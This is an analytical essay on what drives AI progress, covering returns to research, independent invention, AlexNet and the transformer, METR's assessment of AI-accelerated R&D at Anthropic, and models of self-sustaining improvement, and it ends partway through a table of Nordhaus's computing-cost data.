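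Patent data pose a newer challenge to the view that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose, while firms' growth after accounting for their patents declined. An essay in Asterisk, *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, suggests that ideas have instead become harder to sell. Patents are an imperfect measure because a firm can file more without having better ideas. The finding is still the best evidence here that inventors have become more productive, but it concerns the whole economy, and the transistor count doesn't depend on how well chips sell.

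### Returns to research in software

Later work has tried to measure how much progress extra research brings in software. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reports a number for each field, called the returns to research. If the returns are 1, efficiency grows in the long run at the same percentage rate as research effort, and if they are 2, it grows at twice that rate.

| Field | Returns to research |
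|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much practice a program needs) | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Linear programming (planning with limited resources) | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Chess has the best data and a single central estimate. Applying the crude division that gave five for Moore's law to chess would probably overstate the returns substantially.

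A fixed workforce cannot sustain exponential growth, even when returns are high. In this model, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress for a while, until new ideas become hard enough to find that the gain disappears. Progress speeds up lastingly only if the workforce starts growing at a faster rate.

The estimates may also be too high for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Because the benefits of methods such as the transformer depend on scale, part of the apparent return to research is due to the growth in compute.

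### How many researchers there are

Records of the AI workforce are poor. *GATE* cites a count of about 20,000 authors of machine-learning papers in 2019 and assumes a ballpark figure of 50,000 AI researchers in 2025. Together these imply growth of about 16% a year, but that rate is rough because it compares a count with a guess.

Headcount has grown much faster at frontier AI companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 940 staff when 2024 ended and 5,300 twenty-one months later, which works out at growth of 2.7× a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* uses Epoch AI's data to derive growth of 3× a year for Anthropic and 1.7× for OpenAI, though market research firms often report higher headcounts. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 to 8,000 staff by the end of 2026, according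 to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. All of these figures include sales and office staff, and a researcher who moves from a university to Anthropic doesn't increase the total number of researchers.

If hiring had driven the change of pace in 2024, progress should have kept speeding up as the companies grew. But the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold. Equal steps on the ECI correspond roughly to equal percentage gains in effective compute, so this looks like Moore's law again, with steady growth but less of it per employee. Progress would probably have slowed without the new staff. Hiring is a more plausible cause of the speed-up inside Anthropic since October 2025, but nobody outside the company knows how many of the new staff do research.

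### Whether someone else would have had the idea

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

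Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, developed the argument that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. He noted that scholars had independently rediscovered this hypothesis for centuries, which is consistent with it. He even held that discoveries with only one discoverer are the cases that need explaining. As the historian of science John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument, these are races in which the other investigators stopped because the winner announced the discovery.

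Such lists leave out the ideas that only one person was working on, so a list of 148 coincidences shows that coincidence is possible but not how common it is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where a central database records completed work before publication, 2.9% of protein structures had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents the rate was about 0.02%.

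Suppose there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that someone else will publish a given idea. It is then far from inevitable that anyone will do so within 20 years, because the chance that nobody does is between 54% and 67%.

But most papers are unimportant, and important problems attract more people. The protein group with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the typical one. If an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the probability of a 20-year wait falls to 12%, and half of such ideas would reappear within about seven years. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the twigs are not. The ideas at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

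Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, started from about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, rather than from known cases of multiple invention. He found parallel efforts for 105 of them. In 72 of those cases (38% of all the inventions), more than one person succeeded or came close. The 72 is the safer figure, because the 105 include workable descriptions that nobody had built. For example, a 1926 patent counts as a parallel effort for the transistor, although the materials of the time would almost certainly not have allowed a working one. Potter also had to judge whether inventors had copied each other, often with little evidence.

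Another test is to compare research communities that worked in isolation. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart, and each side developed whole subjects that the other neglected. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. A large, well-trained community can evidently miss an idea for decades if its members are working on other things.

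### AlexNet

AlexNet is the strongest candidate for an invention that changed the pace of AI. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right category about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the best rival program.

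Most of the ideas in AlexNet were old. It was a convolutional network, in which the same small filters scan every part of a picture, so that a pattern learned in one corner can be recognised in another. Kunihiko Fukushima had described a network of this kind in 1980. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and others used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. AlexNet also used a few recent techniques, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

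The chips and pictures, by contrast, were new. Nvidia had released software in 2007 that let ordinary programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. Fei-Fei Li's group had built ImageNet by paying people online to label photographs, which gave the contestants 1.2 million training images. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in less than a week. Nvidia later estimated that a general-purpose processor was 35 times slower for a similar network. At that rate, each attempt would have taken about seven months, and researchers usually need more than one.

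Training AlexNet would have been impractical in 1989. Based on the pre-2010 trend in training compute, a comparable project that year would have had about 1/14,000 of AlexNet's compute, so AlexNet's week of training would have taken more than two centuries.

Other researchers were close to a similar result. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland were already training convolutional networks on graphics chips, and in 2011 their program recognised traffic signs more accurately than people did. The labelled photographs were freely available and the contest ran every year, so if the Toronto team had never entered, a similar result would perhaps have come one or two years later.

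The delay might have been longer. Most specialists in computer vision did not expect much from neural networks, so only a few groups were trying them, which makes them the kind of idea that Clancy considers fragile. A small community had kept working on the method through years of indifference. If it had dispersed, the method might have gone unused until someone rediscovered the literature, even with the chips and photographs available. Even so, a delay would have moved the growth in compute to later years, but would not obviously have slowed that growth once it began.

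### The transformer

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in June 2017. Its central component, attention, lets a network weigh how relevant every other token is to the one it is processing. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already added attention in 2014 to a translation program that still read words in sequence. In 2016 a team at Google used it without sequential reading to compare pairs of sentences. The 2017 paper's contribution was to build a complete translation system out of attention and show that it worked better.

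A month earlier, researchers at Facebook had published a directly competing translation system based on convolutional networks, which also processed words in parallel and beat Google's older sequential system. So several groups were trying to remove the bottleneck of sequential processing, and most of the parts they needed were already public. Without Google's new design, a delay of one to three years is plausible, though nobody can test this, and the field might have settled on a different design.

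How much such a delay would have slowed AI progress depends on when it happened. The transformer's advantage grows with scale and training runs in 2018 were still small, so waiting until 2019 or 2020 would have made relatively little difference, provided that developers then adopted the transformer quickly. Not having it in 2023 would have slowed progress far more, but by then the field would have had six more years to find it or something as good.

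Reasoning models followed a similar course. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing its method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025 and described how it was trained. DeepSeek knew that OpenAI had succeeded, so its discovery was not fully independent. But the gap of only four months suggests that several laboratories could have developed the method once the underlying language models were good enough.

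### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use computation win by a large margin. In his view, researchers have persistently overrated their own cleverness. They usually treat the available compute as fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly more than the length of a typical research project, much more compute becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the handcrafted one.

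In chess, a standard example, many researchers hoped to capture how grandmasters think, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Similarly, in computer vision, AlexNet learned its own visual features and outperformed programs that used features designed by people.

Sutton's lesson is about which ideas succeed, so ideas still matter. People had to invent general methods such as backpropagation and attention. Convolution even builds in the human knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's defenders can reply that in 2020 transformers without convolution matched or beat convolutional networks at recognising images, given enough data.

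The expert-written examples and practice tasks that developers now buy fit Sutton's argument less well, because they bring in human knowledge through the data rather than the program. Models still learn from this data using general methods, but those methods haven't removed the need for experts.

Sutton gave the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for his lesson. That explanation fits the decades before 2010 better than those since, when higher spending accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute. Companies could spend that much because the general methods repaid it, so the methods helped create the abundance of compute that made them succeed. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling has kept working but asks for what range of problems it will continue to do so. That range can't be inferred from past successes, particularly for work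 whose results a computer cannot check.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can look like failures for years if they need machines that nobody has built. Neural networks are a good example, since they needed cheap parallel arithmetic, which chips made for video games provided.

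If Hooker is right, the date of a breakthrough is weak evidence of how inventive people were at the time. The ideas behind AlexNet were decades old, and researchers in the 1990s lacked suitable chips more than imagination. The transformer also benefited from suiting the available hardware. It processes all the tokens in a training text at once, which keeps a graphics chip much busier than an LSTM does.

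One reply is that suitability for cheap hardware is a real advantage, since a method that is better in principle but costs 100 times as much to run is worse for most purposes. Hooker is concerned about the longer term, because engineers could have made other kinds of hardware. As chips become more specialised, trying anything else also becomes more expensive. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of companies that optimise chips for transformers and so neglect text diffusion, which produces a passage by repeatedly refining the whole of it. Nobody can say how much progress this has prevented, because the neglected ideas were never properly tested.

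*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers also influence the design of hardware. They can write software for planned chips before these are widely available, which gives manufacturers a market, or they can design methods and chips together. The history after 2012 supports this. Gamers' spending funded the chips that trained AlexNet, and those chips suited neural networks largely by luck. Nvidia's engineers then deliberately improved the match by adding matrix units, because companies using neural networks had become valuable customers.

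### What money buys

Money and ingenuity seem like rival explanations only if we credit each factor in effective compute to one or the other. Better chips and better software depend on both. Developers buy the chips, but the price of computation falls because of the work of many thousands of engineers. An 18-fold rise in research effort measures how much invention chipmakers had to pay for. Software takes ingenuity to write, and companies pay for the people who write it and the machines they test it on.

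*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) treats research itself as a product of computers and people. A common formula for this is

new knowledge = A × K^a × L^b

where K is computing equipment, L is the number of researchers, and A, a and b are constants. The inputs multiply, like a rectangle's length and width, so the useful question is again which of them changed.

Money buys extra chips more easily than extra research labour. A company can double its chips by doubling its order, if the supplier has them, but doubling research budgets partly bids up the salaries of people already in the field. *GATE* assumes that doubling spending on software research raises effective labour by only 27%, and that this makes software improve 10% faster. (The assumption draws loosely on data from computer chess.) Money also can't always buy the right kind of labour. *What if automating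 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

AI companies have expanded their computing faster than their staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown 4× a year and its workforce roughly 2.7×, while OpenAI's compute spending has grown 3× and its workforce roughly 1.7×. Compute spending per employee has therefore risen by about 1.5× a year at Anthropic and 1.8× at OpenAI, though much of that compute serves customers rather than researchers. A researcher who can run twice as many experiments will probably find more ideas without being any cleverer. Those extra ideas would look like greater inventiveness in a study that measured effort by the number of researchers, but like the result of greater effort in one that measured it by research spending.

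## How far AI now speeds up its own development

AI companies now use their own models to do much of the work of building the next ones, which could explain why progress at Anthropic has sped up since October 2025. But people who say that AI is "improving itself" can mean very different things.

Most often, AI helps human researchers, for example by writing the code for an experiment that a person has designed. AI could also do research alone, choosing the questions, running the experiments and judging the results without human correction. In a self-sustaining loop, AI would improve AI so much that progress would keep its pace even if companies stopped adding chips and staff. AI can make research twice as fast without creating such a loop. Even if AI did all the research, progress could keep slowing if the remaining ideas became hard enough to find.

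So far, almost all the evidence is about AI helping human researchers. Naam describes a graph from Anthropic in which Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for the eleven weeks to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

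The records covered models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three by codename, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. METR saw these models' scores but did not try the models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that dating each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

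METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which thezvi quotes, also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

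METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to redact most of what METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

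Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. That analysis would be much more useful if it included the measures missing from METR's report, rather than only another overall estimate.

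Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this than before, because its tests were becoming too easy for the models. Brinsa writes that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up, although Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration.

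### How firm the benchmark figure is

Estimates of the speed-up have risen as newer models entered the data. Anthropic gave a figure of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and later 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not yet released. A real acceleration would produce rising estimates like these, but they also depend heavily on a few recent models. thezvi concedes that the public models alone would support a different account, in which scores jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and then rose at the old rate.

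METR also tried other methods, which gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). A result of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling. If Anthropic's recent pace was measured correctly but its earlier pace was really 36% higher than measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4. Some of Anthropic's recent progress may also come from catching up with its competitors. METR lists an unusually slow start as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

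AECI also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and models now score close to the maximum on more of its benchmarks. These problems do not necessarily exaggerate the speed-up. METR found signs that AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. Even so, a doubling of the growth rate on AECI is not evidence that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at managing a project or judging which scientific question matters.

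### From ruling out compute to crediting AI

The public part of the argument for AI's role runs roughly as follows:

1. The capabilities of Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.
2. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so software progress must have sped up.
3. New ideas get harder to find, so faster software progress usually requires much more of some other research input.
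4. Anthropic's use of AI has grown enormously, and its researchers say that AI helps them a great deal. AI therefore probably caused most of the speed-up.

METR's finding about compute contradicts Todd's suggestion that the jump to Claude Mythos Preview came from an unusually large training run. METR saw the compute records, which are much better evidence than the model's high price. A single large run could explain part of the jump from one model to the next. But to explain a year of faster progress, each new run would have had to exceed the old trend by more than the one before.

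With training compute ruled out as a cause of the speed-up, software progress must have accelerated more than overall progress. If compute and software each contributed 0.5 to Anthropic's earlier pace of 1, and compute still contributes 0.5, software must now contribute 1.4 for the total to reach 1.9, which is 2.8 times its earlier contribution. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, software would have contributed only 0.68 without that additional help, so AI has roughly doubled the pace of software progress.

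The last step of the argument is much weaker than the second. Training compute is only one alternative to AI's help as an explanation. Anthropic has also hired quickly, bought more training data and spent much more on compute, both for experiments and for final training runs. Its researchers may also have found a few unusually good methods. METR had data on headcount and experiments, so it may have had good reasons to discount these causes, but the public cannot see those reasons. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

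METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered greatly in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, to human research. If AI now supplies 80% of the speed-up, either those earlier causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or the total pace kept rising during the year. METR reports signs of recent further growth, which support the second possibility. In that case, 1.9 is an average that understates the current pace.

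OpenAI's researchers have AI tools similar in quality to Anthropic's. If such tools had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, they should have had a clear effect at OpenAI too. But since August 2025, OpenAI's scores on its own version of the index have risen only about 17% faster than the industry's frontier. The comparison is rough, because the two companies use different indexes and the OpenAI average includes months before its tools were at their best. It still suggests that something specific to Anthropic, such as catching up, caused part of Anthropic's speed-up.

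METR's claim that AI is now an important cause is therefore credible, but its figure of 80% is an informed guess, so trusting it means relying on the judgement of people who saw the evidence.

### What researchers say about their own productivity

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the benchmarks suggest. In informal polls on the messaging program Slack in October 2026, they estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express calls 12 the average answer, but EconoTimes calls it the highest. A few months earlier, their estimates for Claude Mythos 5 were half as large. For Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users had reported a median twofold gain, according to a post that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong.

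METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered them with little thought. One person's gain also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor, since colleagues still have to review the work and share the available chips.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines what a fourfold productivity gain from AI would mean. A company with such a gain would have no preference between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considers a gain this large very unlikely for Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic's staff had reported about a fourfold gain in a survey.

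Surveys outside Anthropic have found smaller gains. In a survey published in May 2026 by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before, which raises speed more than value. METR's own staff gave some of the lowest estimates. In the same month, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging their own productivity.

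A randomised trial would be more reliable, but METR (2026) found that the spread of AI tools had made it harder to measure productivity this way. METR recruited 57 software developers from August 2025 and paid them $50 an hour. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Developers who rely on AI have good reason to avoid a study that may forbid it, or to withhold the tasks on which it helps most, and the trial would then miss the largest gains.

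Even if staff report their productivity accurately, they use a different baseline from METR's. Staff compare their work now with working without any AI, whereas METR compares Anthropic's progress now with its progress up to October 2025. Many staff were already using AI by then. If it had doubled their productivity, a rise to 12 times their productivity without AI would be only a sixfold improvement over the earlier period.

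In its technical report on Mythos Preview, which Naam quotes, Anthropic made its own rough estimate of how individual productivity gains translate into overall progress. The average reported productivity gain was about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If the effect follows a power law, a 12-fold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 and a sixfold gain by 1.4.

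METR's figures imply that the extra help from AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6, because if AI supplied 80% of the acceleration, progress without that help would have been 1.18 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. The polls therefore conflict less with METR's assessment than comparing 12 with 2 suggests. This is only weak support, because both the polls and the conversion rest on rough guesses.

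### Why faster coding speeds up research less

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality.

Even a real eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up research much less. A project might take ten hours, with five spent coding and five spent choosing the experiment, waiting for it to run and interpreting the results. If AI made only the coding eight times faster, the coding would take 0.625 hours and the whole project 5.625, making the project 1.78 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the project would still take five hours, so faster coding alone could at most double its speed.

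The effect on overall progress is smaller still, because part of that progress comes from growth in training compute. If compute and software each contribute half, making software research 1.78 times as fast makes overall progress 1.39 times as fast. For METR's assessment to hold under the same assumption, AI must have doubled the pace of software progress. To do that, AI would have to make coding almost instantaneous or help with the rest of the work too.

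Researchers don't have to keep doing the same mix of work, however. When code becomes cheap, they can write more of it, for instance by building a tool that finds faults in an experiment before an expensive run. Economists often describe such substitution with a formula like this:

output = coding^½ × other work^½

If output grows with the square root of the amount of code, an eightfold increase in code, with the same amount of other work, multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that several standard economic models all implied that coding agents alone more than double output per researcher. This result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

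The eightfold figure measures code produced, so it helps show which calculation applies. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, researchers working 1.78 times as fast would produce only 1.78 times as much. They must therefore be using more code for each project, which would support Kwa, or writing longer code for the same purpose, which would mean that much of the gain is illusory.

Gains on narrow tests can be even larger. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's real training runs can't have improved nearly as much, because cutting their cost by a factor of 17 in a year would have had an enormous effect on capabilities. The test probably allows savings that engineers made long ago in the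 company's own code.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

In OpenAI's figures, the gains are smaller for measures closer to finished research. According to Naam, each OpenAI researcher used 124 times as many tokens as the company's 2025 average, and engineers shipped about 7 times as many lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

AI may not even have caused that last increase. OpenAI's spending on compute per employee has grown about as fast, so researchers could have run more experiments just because they had more chips. But a count of experiments doesn't measure improvements in their quality. If chips limit how many experiments a team can run, AI would help mainly by choosing better ones and catching mistakes before they waste compute.

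OpenAI also credited automation with a smaller role in its recent pre-training gains than METR credited it with at Anthropic. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show whether its research has become faster.

Both companies' agents are still unreliable when they work alone. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. A project of 20 such tasks in a row would succeed about 5% of the time if nobody corrected any mistakes. Agents can often notice an error and try again, so this calculation underestimates what they could achieve, but it shows why human supervision is still so valuable.

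METR found something similar at Anthropic. *Bot Mutiny* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

### When improvement sustains itself

Whether AI research could sustain itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and so on the returns to research, r. If E is all the research effort so far and A is the efficiency of software, then

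A ∝ E^r

Doubling cumulative effort therefore multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, as if the workforce had doubled. But the next doubling of efficiency also takes more work than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

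2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this factor is less than 1, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer. The table shows what would happen if the first doubling took 12 months.

| Returns to research (r) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17.0 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
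| 2.4 | 12 months | 8.0 months | 5.3 months |

The lowest and highest values are the ends of the 90% interval for computer vision in *Estimating Idea Production*, so the best available measurements are compatible with either outcome. The trend in the last row also can't continue forever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into three years. Some other limit would have to slow it before then.

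Chips are one such limit, because researchers need them for experiments. If research effort depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, doubling the AI workforce alone multiplies effort by only √2. The time for each doubling then changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − ½), so r has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. Better software partly makes up for this by reducing the compute each experiment needs, which lowers the threshold again. But with a fixed number of chips, r could be lower than the estimates, which come from a period when compute was growing fast.

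AI can speed up research without fully automating it, but the work that still needs people then limits how fast AI can improve itself, as chips do. As long as a project needs five hours of human attention, a better model can't shorten it below five hours. A self-sustaining loop therefore requires AI to do nearly all of the work, including the parts it now does worst.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

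Naam estimates that the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, with each gain in AI leading to another of the same size. By this estimate, a gain of 10 units would lead to a further 1 to 2 units, then ever smaller gains, for a total of 11.1 to 12.5. AI would speed up progress somewhat, but progress would still depend on people and companies supplying new ideas, staff and chips.

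The case rests mainly on how little of the increase in AI's output turns into research progress. At OpenAI, 124 times as many tokens accompanied 1.6 times as many experiments. Anthropic's own conversion from productivity to progress implied that a fourfold productivity gain was far too small to double the pace of progress. Naam accepts that AI will eventually improve itself autonomously and that it already surpasses people in some fields where a computer can check every result, but he doubts that this will lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

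However, the fall in the ratio from 124 to 1.6 is a poor guide to how much the most useful tokens contribute, because tokens are cheap and researchers now use them for minor tasks that they would previously have skipped. The size of the loop depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, and OpenAI did not test what would happen if its researchers went back to an older model.

METR found no significant limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But thezvi quotes METR's warning that it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

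Forecasters who expected only a small effect have also had to revise their views. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that progress would speed up by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's records of who does its research. On that trend, Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Extending the trend that far assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than what came before, and the record so far gives reason to doubt this. Claude already takes part in more than 90% of the tasks, yet people still have to contribute to every one. Getting AI from doing most of a task to doing all of it may take longer than earlier progress suggests, because AI must notice its own mistakes and judge well what to try next.

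Naam and METR could both be right about the present. AI may have made Anthropic's progress 1.6 times as fast while the company kept adding chips and researchers. That is a large effect, but nobody has yet seen whether progress would continue if those inputs stopped growing. If growth in budgets and staff slowed and software progress kept its pace, that would be strong evidence that AI's speed-up of its own development was close to sustaining itself. If software progress soon slowed too, Naam would probably be right that people and money were still driving most of it.

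## Claims that progress drives itself or has a non-human source

METR and Naam disagree about whether AI research could soon sustain itself. Some writers make the much stronger claim that technology has driven its own progress for a century or more, while others credit a source outside human society. These claims compete with the explanations examined so far only if they predict something we wouldn't expect from better chips, more money and ordinary research.

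### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technology develops as life does, because each stage provides the tools for building the next one faster. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into a technology as it becomes better value, and so speed up its progress. He says each way of computing improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, when a new one takes over. He counts five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

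He compared 49 well-known machines by how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

Kurzweil's explanation includes a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computation. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computation people do, which is N × V. It follows that

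growth rate of W = k × N

where k is a constant. If spending stays level, knowledge and computing power grow at a steady exponential rate. They accelerate only if spending rises. So even in Kurzweil's own model, better tools explain why computers keep improving, but money explains why the improvement speeds up.

The model also takes for granted that ideas don't get harder to find. By its rule, 18 times the resources would make progress 18 times as fast, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that an 18-fold rise in research effort only kept Moore's law going at its old rate. (N is spending on computation, not on research, but that grew enormously over the same period too.)

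Some of Kurzweil's forecasts can be checked. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's 2024 chip reaches that speed only on 4-bit numbers and by skipping zeros, and it cost $30,000 to $40,000. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two of the gap. His fitted formula also implies that the computing power a dollar buys should now more than double every year, but for AI chips it has grown by about 41% a year on average since 2007. He was right that computing would keep improving after transistors began shrinking more slowly. But he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over, and designers mostly turned to parallel chips and numbers with fewer bits.

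### Two centuries of computing costs

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer and fuller series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), comparing 253 devices with a person doing arithmetic by hand. Because the typical tasks changed over the years, he linked several measures, from the speed of addition on early calculators to standard test programs on modern computers. By 2006, a calculation cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had in 1850, after inflation. The table converts his logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages.

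| Period | Yearly growth in computing power per dollar |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 57% |
| 1955–1965 | 53% |
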